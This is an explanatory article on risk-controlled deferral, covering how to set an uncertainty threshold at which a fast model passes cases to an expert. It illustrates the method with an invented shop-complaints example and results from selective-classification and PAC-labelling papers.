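# Risk-controlled deferral: setting the uncertainty threshold at which a fast model hands a case to an expert

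## A fast model, an expert and a threshold between them

Risk-controlled deferral is a statistical method for dividing decisions between a fast automatic predictor and a slower, more reliable source of answers, usually a person. The predictor gives each case a number that measures how uncertain its answer is. When the number exceeds a cutoff, the case goes to the person; otherwise the predictor's answer stands. The method uses a sample of cases that the person has already answered to choose a cutoff that will, with a stated probability, keep the error rate of the combined system within a limit the user set beforehand.

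*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example of such a predictor, a family of "decision models". A decision model reads a question with a list of options and returns one probability per option in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter version takes about 93 milliseconds on one graphics processor. In one illustration, a parcel has arrived damaged, and the model assigns a probability of 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalation and 0.04 to asking for more information. An application can issue the refund, or it can treat 0.64 as too low and pass the case to a person.

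Accepting only answers with a high top probability improves accuracy. On a benchmark sample, the model was right on 81.5% of all questions, 95.0% of those where its top probability was at least 0.8, and 97.4% of those where it was at least 0.9. But only 68% of the questions reached the first threshold, and 56% reached the second. These are observed frequencies on one sample, and an organization that must keep its error rate under a limit on future cases needs to know how far it can rely on them.

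### The rule and its terms

The cheap predictor is the *fast model*, and the costly source is the *expert*. In some experiments the expert is a stronger model instead of a person. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), for instance, uses a language model that reasons at length as the expert and a sibling that answers directly as the fast model. The *uncertainty score* U(x) is a number for each case x, here between 0 and 1, and higher when the fast model's answer is more doubtful. A simple choice for a decision model is one minus its top probability, which gives the damaged parcel a score of 0.36. The *threshold* u is the cutoff, and the rule reads:

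- if U(x) < u, use the fast model's answer;
- if U(x) ≥ u, use the expert's answer.

The refund goes out automatically if the threshold is 0.4, but a person looks at the parcel first if it is 0.3. Handing a case to the expert is called *deferral*, and the share of cases the fast model keeps is its *coverage*.

A case whose uncertainty score equals the threshold goes to the expert. No score is below 0, so a threshold of 0 sends every case to the expert, including those that score exactly 0. The user therefore always has a safe rule to fall back on, however poor the fast model is.

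The *loss* measures how bad a fast answer is compared with the expert's. The simplest version, zero-one loss, is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Other losses assign larger values to worse errors. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of brain scans, where missing a stroke might have a loss of 100 and failing to list "normal" only 0.1. A deferred case has a loss of 0 by convention, because the expert's answer is the standard of comparison, even though the expert may be wrong.

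Averaging the expected loss over all cases, with the deferred ones counted as zero, gives the *overall risk* R(u). (Averaging over the kept cases alone gives a different and usually larger number, the accepted-case risk.) The user then chooses two more numbers. The *tolerance* ε is the largest risk the user will accept. The *failure probability* α is the chance the user will allow that calibration yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds ε. If û stands for the threshold that the procedure selects, the aim is

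P( R(û) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability in this formula is over the random draw of the calibration sample. R is already an average of the loss over all future cases. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the procedure can exceed the limit only when the calibration set is unlucky, and the user caps the chance of that. Bates and colleagues write α for the tolerance and δ for the failure probability, whereas the notation here follows more recent work on deferral.

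### What each set of data is for

Training data are used to build the fast model and, if the score is learned, the score as well. The *calibration set* consists of cases with expert labels and is used only to choose the threshold. The *held-out test set* is also labeled and is used only to check the threshold after it is chosen. Deployment data are the cases that arrive once the system is running. Many of these never get an expert label, because the expert sees only the cases the rule defers. A wrong answer from the fast model on a case it keeps goes unnoticed unless someone audits it, which is a good reason to want a guarantee before deployment.

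Using the same cases for more than one of these roles makes the result unreliable. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on the cases it trained on than on new ones, so an error rate measured on training cases tends to be too low. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results is using the test set as calibration data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore splits the validation images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition benchmark, into two halves of about 5,000, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it. *PAC Reasoning* divides a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems into 300 for calibration and 200 for testing. The user also has to choose the fast model, the score, the loss and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.

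The guarantee for future cases assumes that the calibration and deployment cases are independent draws from one distribution. "One distribution" means that both sets come from the same underlying mix of easy and hard cases. "Independent" means that an error on one case carries no information about errors on another. A shop comes close to meeting this assumption if it samples its calibration cases at random from a long stretch of ordinary complaints. A run of 500 complaints after one botched shipment violates the assumption because the complaints resemble each other, so they hold less information than 500 independent cases would, and they may look little like next month's.

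Bates and colleagues note that the fast model's training data can come from a quite different source, as long as the calibration cases match later cases. The guarantee therefore still holds if the fast model is badly trained, but more cases go to the expert.

### Five hundred complaints

In this invented example, a shop has 500 customer complaints that its staff have already decided, and it wants a fast model to take over part of the work. It will accept wrong decisions on at most 3% of all complaints (ε = 3%), and a 5% chance that calibration produces a threshold that breaks that limit (α = 5%). It considers five candidate thresholds and uses zero-one loss.

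| Threshold u | Complaints the fast model keeps | Complaints deferred | Errors among those kept | Errors as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 350 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 260 | 240 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 340 | 160 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 100 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 440 | 60 | 16 | 3.2% |

The obvious procedure is to choose the largest threshold whose observed error is under 3%. That rules out 0.5 and selects 0.4, so the shop would settle 80% of its complaints automatically.

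This procedure does not use α, so it does not limit the chance of passing an unsafe threshold to the 5% the shop asked for. Suppose the true overall risk at some threshold is just above 3%, which makes the threshold unsafe by the shop's standard. A sample of 500 complaints would contain about 15 errors on average, but about 46% of samples would contain 14 or fewer, and the procedure would then pass the threshold. If the true risk were 3.5%, the threshold would still pass in about 24% of samples.

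The threshold of 0.4 is closer to the 3% limit than its observed error rate of 1.8% suggests. If the true risk at 0.4 were exactly 3%, a sample of 500 would contain nine or fewer errors about 6.7% of the time, which is already more often than the shop allows. The shop also looked at several thresholds and took the largest one that passed, so it had more than one chance to choose too high a threshold by luck.

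*PAC Reasoning* uses this procedure as one of its baselines, called "Naive control", and measures loss against the reasoning model. On the mathematics problems, with a tolerance of 3%, the loss on the held-out test set stayed within the limit in 36 of 100 repeated runs. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with a tolerance of 8%, it stayed within the limit in none of 100. The sampling noise just described should make roughly half the runs fail, which is closer to the mathematics result, so the failure of every run on the puzzles presumably has a further cause.

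The remedy is to replace the observed error with a more cautious number. An *upper confidence bound* for a threshold u is a quantity, call it R⁺(u), that one computes from the calibration data and that satisfies

P( R(u) ≤ R⁺(u) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The true risk R(u) is fixed but unknown, and the bound varies with the sample. If the shop repeatedly drew 500 fresh complaints and recomputed the bound, the bound would fall below the true risk in at most 5% of the draws. The shop therefore accepts a threshold only if its bound is at most 3%. The gap between the observed error and the bound allows for chance variation in the sample, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows. This definition covers a single threshold fixed in advance, so choosing among five candidates needs a separate argument.

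### From the reject option to PAC Reasoning

Letting a machine decline to answer, which became known as classification with a reject option, goes back at least to the early days of machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of printed characters, blurred by wear and noise, as a problem in decision theory, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rate of rejection. Chow's solution assumes that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities, but a shop with 500 old complaints knows none of them.

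El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the problem for a finite sample from an unknown distribution. They adopted the name "selective classification" and formally defined coverage and risk, with risk as the average loss on the accepted cases. Their theory covers the favourable case in which some classifier in the family under study makes no errors. They also wrote that a practical system should take an error limit, such as 2%, and a small sample, and return a classifier that stays within the limit with high probability while answering as many cases as possible.

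Geifman and El-Yaniv built such a system for deep neural networks in 2017 by setting a threshold on the confidence of an already trained network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the system answered for almost 60% of the pictures, with an error rate guaranteed to be at most 2% with probability 99.9%. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. For the remaining pictures the system output "don't know", with no expert to take over, so the 2% limit applied only to the pictures it answered.

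The method of Bates and colleagues returns a set of plausible labels, rather than deferring cases, and enlarges the set until the risk is low enough. Later work on deferral uses the same underlying scheme. A single adjustable number controls the risk, which can move in only one direction as the number increases, and an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting determines how far the number can be adjusted. The scheme works for many kinds of loss besides simple errors.

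In June 2025, *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) added an expert to a scheme of this kind. The aim is to label a fixed dataset cheaply, using AI labels where the uncertainty score is below the threshold and expert labels everywhere else. "Probably" refers to the 1 − α and "approximately" to the ε. Because the dataset is treated as given, the only randomness in the guarantee comes from the labelling procedure, chiefly the random selection of items that the expert labels at the outset. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about where the data came from, but it doesn't cover data outside the set. *PAC Reasoning*, from October 2025, applies the same rule to future cases, so it needs the independent draws. It aims to save computation by using the slower reasoning model only on questions where the quick one is unsure.

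From 2017 onward, the threshold methods in this line take a trained fast model and its score as given and set only the threshold. A model trained to defer instead learns when to hand over a case during training, as in *SelectiveNet* (2019), a neural network with a built-in reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that the best coverage requires training the classifier and the rejection rule together, and they called their own 2017 threshold method a first step. That method can also set a risk-controlling threshold on a network like *SelectiveNet* after training. Setting the threshold afterwards lets the shop use a model it bought from someone else and change the 3% without retraining anything.

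## Two meanings of the rule's error rate

At a threshold of 0.4, the shop's fast model answered 400 of the 500 complaints and got 9 of those wrong. The 9 errors are 1.8% of all the complaints, but 2.25% of the ones the model answered. Either figure could be called "the error rate", so a 3% limit means something different depending on which one it applies to.

### The definitions and the link between them

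In symbols, with ℓ for the loss on a case and 1{U(x) < u} equal to 1 if the fast model keeps the case and 0 otherwise, the overall risk is

R(u) = E[ ℓ · 1{U(x) < u} ],

where E is the average over all cases that arrive. Coverage is c(u) = P( U(x) < u ), and the accepted-case risk is the average loss among the kept cases:

r(u) = E[ ℓ | U(x) < u ] = R(u) / c(u).

The second equality holds because R(u) already contains all the loss from kept cases and c(u) is the share of cases that produced it. Rearranging gives the identity

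R(u) = c(u) × r(u).

If the rule defers everything, R is 0 and r has no value, since there are no kept cases to average over.

The identity converts published results from one risk to the other. With a 2% target for accepted-case risk on CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv's system answered 84.66% of the test images and got 1.49% of those wrong, which is 1.26% of all the images. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) is a study of small language models that state a confidence score with each answer and defer to a person when the score is low. Only three combinations of model and test met a 20% limit on accepted-case risk. The last column of the table below is the product of the two before it.

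| Model and test | Coverage | Accepted-case risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, questions built around common misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% |

The third combination has the highest accepted-case risk and the lowest overall risk, because a person answers more than half of its questions.

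### Which way each risk can move

Take two thresholds u < v. The rule with threshold v keeps everything that the rule with u keeps, plus the cases that score between them. As *PAC Reasoning* shows in one line,

R(v) − R(u) = E[ ℓ · 1{u ≤ U(x) < v} ] ≥ 0,

because a loss is never negative. Overall risk can therefore only rise or stay level as the threshold goes up. The argument doesn't need the uncertainty score to be any good, and it would hold for a score drawn at random.

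Accepted-case risk has no such property. Raising the threshold adds a batch of cases, and the new risk is a weighted average of the old risk and the batch's error rate, so it falls whenever the model is more accurate on the batch than on the cases already accepted. This never happens in the shop's original table, where the error rates of the successive batches are 0%, 1.8%, 3.8%, 6.7% and 17.5%. But suppose the fast model gives wrong answers with low uncertainty on one kind of complaint, such as those with forged receipts, and makes five errors among the first 150 complaints instead of none. The other batches stay the same.

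| Threshold u | Complaints kept | Errors among them | Overall risk | Accepted-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 260 | 7 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 340 | 10 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 14 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 440 | 21 | 4.2% | 4.8% |

These are observed rates, used here in place of the true risks. As the threshold rises, accepted-case risk first falls and then climbs. Under a 3% limit on that risk, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 are acceptable but 0.1 and 0.4 are not, which complicates the search for a threshold. With overall risk, every threshold below an acceptable one is also acceptable.

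*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains the difference by following a single error as the rule accepts cases one at a time, most confident first. With N cases in total, the error adds a fixed 1/N to the overall risk. It adds 1/t to the accepted-case risk, where t is the number of cases accepted so far, so a confident error counts heavily at first and less with each later case. During a run of correct answers, the accepted-case risk falls while the overall risk stays the same.

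How often this matters depends on the score. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and they describe the accepted-case risk as "near-monotonic". That description is fair for a score that ranks answers well, but some scores rank them poorly. Shen tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, among other models, on the misconception questions. When one of its right answers was paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the right answer had the higher confidence only 46.8% of the time. With a score like that, the most confident answers are no safer than the rest, and a falling accepted-case risk would be unsurprising.

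Some calibration methods depend on a loss that moves in only one direction. Conformal risk control, which limits the expected loss on the next case, is one of them, and Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, points out that its original algorithm can fail arbitrarily badly without that property. One way to handle the accepted-case limit is to remove the division. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, use the fact that, as long as coverage is above zero, r(u) ≤ ε holds exactly when

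E[ (ℓ − ε) · 1{U(x) < u} ] ≤ 0.

With zero-one loss and a 3% tolerance, a kept error contributes +0.97 to this average, a kept correct answer −0.03, and a deferred case nothing. It therefore takes 33 kept correct answers to offset one kept error. The rewritten loss still rises at some points and falls at others as the threshold increases, so *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), which uses the same form, does not treat it as monotone.

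The overall limit can be written in the same form, as E[ ℓ · 1{U(x) < u} − ε ] ≤ 0. Every arriving case, including those the expert answers, adds ε = 0.03 to the number of errors allowed. At a threshold of 0.4, the model keeps 400 of the shop's 500 complaints, so the overall limit allows 15 errors and the accepted-case limit allows 12.

### What each number leaves out

Overall risk divides errors by all cases, including deferred ones, so it can be low even when a large share of automatic answers are wrong. Suppose the shop's fast model keeps only 100 of the 500 complaints and gets 10 of them wrong. Coverage is 20% and the overall risk is 2%, under the 3% limit, but the accepted-case risk is 10%. An overall limit of ε allows an accepted-case risk of up to ε / c(u). At 3% coverage or below, the shop's limit would allow every automatic decision to be wrong.

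Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, measured how large the gap can be. They ran the labelling method of Candès and colleagues with a 5% limit on overall error and counted the errors among the machine labels it accepted. On ImageNet, 12.94% of the accepted labels from the image model CLIP were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, 6.93% of those from the language model Qwen3-32B were wrong. These results are consistent with the method's guarantee, which does not cover the accepted labels alone, and Huang and colleagues call the comparison informal. Their other figures allow a rough check with the identity. CLIP labelled about 60% of all the images correctly, and the method accepted about 54% of those correct labels. Coverage was therefore about 37% and overall error about 4.8%, just under the 5% limit.

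A limit on accepted-case risk does not set a minimum coverage. The shop could meet the limit by automating five easy complaints and sending the other 495 to its staff. Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they ran Geifman and El-Yaniv's method on a set of programming problems with a 5% limit. The method accepted only about 1% of the language model's answers, even though the model was wrong on just 2.32% of the problems and accepting every answer would have met the limit.

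The limit does put a ceiling on coverage when the fast model is weak. Let μ be its average loss if it answered everything, with losses between 0 and 1, and suppose μ is above ε. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, splits μ into the loss on kept cases, which is at most ε · c under the limit, and the loss on deferred cases, which is at most 1 − c even if the fast model would have got all of them wrong. So μ ≤ ε · c + (1 − c), and the deferral rate must be at least

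(μ − ε) / (1 − ε).

A 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text has μ = 0.24, so with a limit of 0.10 it must send at least 15.6% of cases to the expert. Under the overall limit, the minimum is μ − ε, or 14%. Both minimums assume a score that finds the worst cases perfectly, so a real system will defer more.

One way to address the missing coverage is to control a second quantity alongside the accepted-case risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does this with a utility that rises with each case the system answers and falls with each one it defers. A rule that defers nearly everything then scores badly even if it makes no errors.

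### Harm per arriving case, or trust in an answer

Overall risk measures the harm done by automatic answers per incoming case. If the shop expects 10,000 complaints next year, an overall risk of 3% means 300 wrong automatic decisions on average, however many complaints the fast model handles. This figure is the one to use for a compensation budget. A customer who receives an automatic refusal is more concerned with how often automatic decisions are wrong, which the accepted-case risk measures. Bai and Jin (2026), whose method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* can limit either risk, similarly recommend the overall version for a fixed risk budget and the accepted-case version when only low-risk cases should go through.

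Candès and colleagues and *PAC Reasoning* both limit overall risk because they are concerned with the combined output of the fast model and the expert. Geifman and El-Yaniv, Jung and colleagues, Shen, and Wang and colleagues limit accepted-case risk. Shen's system also hands deferred questions to a person, so having an expert behind the fast model doesn't determine which risk to limit. Because coverage is never above 1, a rule that keeps accepted-case risk within 3% also keeps overall risk within 3%, but a rule that meets the overall limit can have a much higher accepted-case risk. A shop that wants both assurances can adopt the accepted-case limit, though this means deferring more cases.

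When a system processes cases in batches, its error rate can be averaged in two ways. Huang and colleagues, like Bai and Jin, compute the share of errors among the accepted cases in each batch and average those shares, whereas r(u) is the average number of errors divided by the average number of accepted cases. Suppose a system handles one batch a day. On half of all days it accepts one case and gets it wrong, and on the other half it accepts 99 and gets them all right. The average daily share of errors is 50%, but only 1% of accepted answers are wrong. The two versions agree when the threshold is fixed and cases are independent, apart from batches in which the system accepts nothing. They can differ when the system chooses what to accept by looking at the whole batch.

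### What counts as a loss

Both risks are averages of ℓ, so a tolerance of 3% means nothing until the user has said what ℓ measures. Zero-one loss is the easiest to interpret, but it has variants. One counts every disagreement with the expert as a loss, which requires only the expert's labels, and those are all the shop has. *PAC Reasoning* also uses reference solutions, and it counts a loss only when the expert is right and the fast model is wrong. Under that definition, an overall risk of 3% means that the combined system's accuracy is at most three percentage points below the expert's.

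That loss gives no credit when the fast model is right and the expert wrong. It would be natural to subtract such cases and limit the net change in accuracy, but the loss would then be −1 on some cases, and the proof that overall risk can only rise would no longer work. (How to treat an expert who is often wrong is a separate problem.)

For answers with several parts, an all-or-nothing loss may be too harsh. Kotte scores name extraction by one minus F1, where F1 combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of true names that the model found. If a text contains four names and the model reports three of them and nothing else, this loss is 0.14, while an exact-match loss would be 1. A 10% tolerance is therefore much looser under the F1 loss than under exact match.

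Differences in harm between errors matter most in fields like medicine. Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 1 to a missed disease and 0.05 to a false alarm, and compares two fast models on 1,000 scans, where both models defer the same number.

| | Missed diseases | False alarms | Overall risk, zero-one loss | Overall risk, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 40 | 4.4% | 0.60% |
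| Model B | 10 | 10 | 2.0% | 1.05% |

Model B makes fewer than half as many errors, but model A does less harm by the hospital's own weights. Only B would meet a 3% limit on zero-one loss, and only A would meet a 1% limit on the weighted loss. The 1% limit allows harm equal to one missed disease per 100 patients, with 20 false alarms counting as much as one missed disease. A hospital that will not accept that trade-off can count missed diseases alone, but then the limit does not restrict false alarms. Bai and Jin use a one-sided loss of this sort in drug discovery, counting the money spent developing inactive compounds that the model selects but not the good compounds it passes over.

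Open-ended writing is harder to score. *PAC Reasoning* converts the fast model's answer and the expert's answer into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture the meaning of a text. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of writing requests, *PAC Reasoning* set the tolerance at 0.08 and measured an average loss of about 0.06.

An overall risk of 0.08 is hard to interpret because it is an average distance from the expert's answers, not the share of answers that are bad. If the fast model keeps 80% of the requests and every answer it gives is at a distance of 0.1 from the expert's, the risk is 0.08, and the differences may be harmless rewording. The risk is also 0.08 if one request in ten gets an answer at a distance of 0.8 and all the others match the expert's exactly. Two medical reports that differ only in the word "no" before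 "fracture" may be very close by this measure. The scale also depends on the embedding model, so replacing that model changes what the tolerance permits.

*PAC Reasoning* provides some evidence that the distance tracks quality. With the semantic loss, its combined system was more accurate on mathematics and logic problems than the fast model alone. But sending some problems to a stronger model would probably raise accuracy under almost any loss, so this result does little to help a user pick a number.

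The tolerance is easier to interpret if the comparison is a yes-or-no judgement. For automated radiology reports, Bai and Jin describe a loss from earlier work that equals 1 when the machine's report and the expert's differ on a set of extracted findings. A 3% limit then applies to the share of reports with such a difference, but differences outside those findings are not counted.

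## The uncertainty score: what it must do and what it need not

The uncertainty score determines the order in which the fast model takes on cases as the threshold rises. A poor order makes the rule defer many cases that the fast model would have got right, but the guarantee still holds. Once the shop has fixed the fast model, the score and a threshold u, each complaint yields one number, which is the loss if U(x) < u and 0 otherwise. The 500 numbers are independent draws with mean R(u), so an upper confidence bound on that mean is valid even if U is unrelated to real doubt, such as the length of the customer's surname. *PAC Reasoning* and Candès and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the score's quality.

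The shop must fix the score before calibration. Suppose it built the score from the 500 calibration labels, giving 1 to each calibration complaint the fast model got wrong and 0 to every other complaint, old or new. At a threshold of 0.5, the fast model would keep only the calibration complaints it got right, so the threshold would pass easily. The rule would then keep every new complaint, including those the fast model gets wrong.

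### What a good order is worth

The shop's fast model made 16 errors on the 440 complaints that scored below 0.5. Suppose it would also get 12 of the other 60 wrong, for a total of 28 errors in 500, or 5.6%. The 3% limit on overall risk allows 15 errors. The table shows how many complaints the model could keep depending on how the score orders them, using the observed counts and leaving no margin for sampling error.

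| Order of the complaints | Complaints kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All errors last | 487 | 97.4% |
| The shop's score, threshold 0.4 | 400 | 80.0% |
| Random | about 268 | 53.6% |
| All errors first | 15 | 3.0% |

Even if the score ranks complaints at random, the fast model can keep more than half of them, because deferred complaints count toward the total but add no errors. Under a 3% limit on accepted-case risk, the model could keep none, because the expected error rate among kept complaints would be 5.6% at every threshold.

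The best order runs from the lowest expected loss to the highest. If a rule kept one complaint and deferred another with a lower expected loss, swapping the two would reduce the risk without changing coverage. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study how to estimate this expected loss for a given input. One way is to add up the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities:

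g(x) = Σₖ ℓ(ŷ, k) · pₖ(x),

where ŷ is the fast model's answer and pₖ(x) is the estimated probability that answer k is correct. With zero-one loss, this is one minus the probability of the chosen answer, or 0.36 for the damaged parcel. If the shop assigns a loss of 1 to refunding a complaint that needed escalation and 0.1 to any other wrong refund, the parcel's expected loss is 0.11 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.135.

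The other way is to train a second model to predict the loss directly. Vasilyev and colleagues compared the two methods on a weak image classifier whose average loss was 1.30. Estimating the loss from a much stronger network's class probabilities gave an average absolute error of 0.28, while the best direct prediction gave 1.09. But if the stronger network took little compute to run, it would be used as the fast model. Probabilities from a network of the same weak type gave an error of 0.96, only slightly better than direct prediction.

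The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common summary of how well a score orders cases. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect order gives 1 and a random order 0.5. The shop's score has an AUROC of about 0.83, if complaints whose scores fall between the same two neighbouring thresholds count as tied.

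The small language models in Shen's study did much worse. Llama 3.2's 46.8% on the misconception questions is an AUROC of 0.468, the lowest in the study, and the highest was 0.655. Accuracy did not predict AUROC. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% of the school science questions right, but its AUROC on them was 0.509. The AUROC is an imperfect guide to coverage because it weights every pair of answers equally, whereas the shop's limit depends on where the first 15 errors fall.

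Improving how the score ranks cases cannot always close the gap to a perfect ordering. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates ranking error from other causes of the gap, including inherently unpredictable labels and a model too simple for the task. If the shop's staff would decide the same complaint differently on different days, no score can predict which decision they will make.

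### The main scores

The formulas below all give a number between 0 and 1. A token is the unit of text a language model writes, either a word or part of a word.

| Score | U(x) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x) | A probability for each possible answer |
| Mean token probability | 1 − (1/T) Σⱼ qⱼ | The probability qⱼ that the model gave each of the T tokens it wrote |
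| Stated confidence | 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ | m replies to a request for a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 |
| Agreement | 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = ŷ} | m further answers yᵢ to the same question |
| Reward | 1 − v(x, ŷ) | A second model that grades the answer, with grades v scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |

The top class probability also suits image classifiers, and Candès and colleagues use it for labelling photographs. For written answers, *PAC Reasoning* uses the mean token probability, which needs no extra computation if the software exposes the probabilities. However, one doubtful step may barely change the mean of a long answer. If 49 tokens have probability 0.99 and the one that determines the answer has 0.30, the uncertainty score (one minus the mean) is only 0.024.

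Stated confidence works through a plain text interface. *PAC Reasoning* shows the fast model the question with a proposed answer, asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and averages ten replies. The replies may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Shen asked models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters once per question, and the median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and test. The smallest models were about as confident as the largest but were wrong far more often.

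Measuring agreement between samples doesn't require the model to state its confidence, but the fast model must run once for each sample, and if it repeats the same mistake every time, the uncertainty score is 0. A reward model can catch such mistakes if it was trained to recognize them. On the mathematics problems, *PAC Reasoning* used a 7-billion-parameter model that grades mathematical reasoning. With a tolerance of 0.045 on the semantic loss, the average test loss was 0.036.

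Numerical predictions need other scores. To rate the sentiment of a phrase, Candès and colleagues asked a language model for an interval, then used its midpoint as the answer and its length as the uncertainty score.

### Rescaling changes nothing

Suppose the shop replaces every score U by V = g(U), where g is strictly increasing, so that a higher U always means a higher V. Shen proves that this leaves the achievable pairs of coverage and risk exactly as they were. The proof, written here for uncertainty scores on a finite set of cases, has two steps:

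1. Take any threshold u on the old score. Because g is strictly increasing, U(x) < u exactly when V(x) < g(u). The threshold g(u) on the new score therefore keeps the same cases.
2. Take any threshold v on the new score, and let u be the smallest old score among the cases that v defers. Every case that v keeps has a lower V than every case it defers, and so a lower U. The threshold u therefore keeps the same cases as v. (If v defers nothing, any u above the highest old score will do.)

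Coverage and risk depend only on which cases the rule keeps, so both scores can achieve the same combinations of the two. The AUROC is also the same, because it depends only on how a score ranks the cases.

Any transformation of the scores must also be applied to the candidate thresholds. If the shop squares its scores, the old threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.16. A simulation in *PAC Reasoning* compressed the scores into narrower and narrower ranges and adjusted the candidates to match, and the rule selected the same cut-off in the ranking in all 12,000 comparisons. This no longer held when the scores were rounded to three decimal places. Average coverage was then 67% when the scores spanned a range of 0.1 and 62% when they spanned 0.01, and at a range of 0.001 the procedure sent every case to the expert.

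### Calibrated confidence is a different goal

Many methods rescale a model's confidence to match its accuracy. A confidence score is *calibrated* if the two match, so that 90% of answers given with confidence 0.9 are right. (The word has a different meaning in "calibration set".) The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

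Temperature scaling is the most common method. For a single stated confidence c, it divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

ĉ = σ( log( c / (1 − c) ) / T ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 at T = 2 and about 0.555 at T = 10. It approaches 0.5 as T grows but never goes below it, because dividing a positive number by a positive number leaves it positive. Shen draws the consequence for a model that is always more than 50% confident and less than 50% accurate. The average of the absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute value of the average difference, so

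ECE ≥ mean confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy.

No choice of temperature T can bring the ECE below this limit. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the misconception questions right, so its limit was 0.276, and its ECE at the best temperature was 0.283. For eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the ECE at the best temperature was within one percentage point of the limit.

Platt scaling can push confidence below one half because it multiplies the log-odds by a slope and then adds a constant. For Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on the science questions, the ECE was 0.687 before any correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. The model was right 25.5% of the time, and Platt scaling brought its confidence close to that accuracy. But with an AUROC of 0.516, the order of the cases was still close to random, so a threshold on the rescaled confidence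 would work no better than before. The rescaling does let people read the threshold as a level of accuracy.

The invariance proof applies to a single number per case. A classifier with several possible answers usually applies the temperature to all its raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this can reorder cases. For example, one complaint might have probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.51, 0.49 and almost nothing. The first has the higher top probability, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become about 0.47 and 0.51, which reverses the order. The effect tends to be small. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE but left the distance to a perfect order largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the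 most.

### Ties and coarse scores

Isotonic regression replaces the confidence scores with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. It merges adjacent confidence levels when accuracy on the labelled data doesn't rise between them. In Shen's study it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. Tied cases all fall on the same side of any threshold, so each merger removes a possible place to set it. If the shop's scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 became one level, the shop could keep 340 complaints or 440, but no longer 400. Keeping 440 would push even the observed error rate above the 3% limit, so the shop would have to keep 340, and coverage would drop from 80% to 68%.

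Shen gives a second reason to avoid isotonic regression here. The method uses the labels to choose which levels to merge, so if it is fitted on the calibration set, the groups of cases a threshold can keep are no longer fixed in advance. Fitting it on separate data would solve that problem, but merging levels would still remove thresholds. Platt scaling with a positive slope has neither drawback, and the slope was positive in all 22 combinations.

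*PAC Reasoning* measured the cost of coarse scores in a simulation with 500 calibration cases. Each case had a position s drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the fast model was wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.20s². If the rule keeps all cases up to position t, the overall risk is

R(t) = 0.01t + (0.20/3)t³,

and a tolerance of 4% would allow a coverage of about 78% if the true risks were known. The simulation then grouped the positions into equally large levels.

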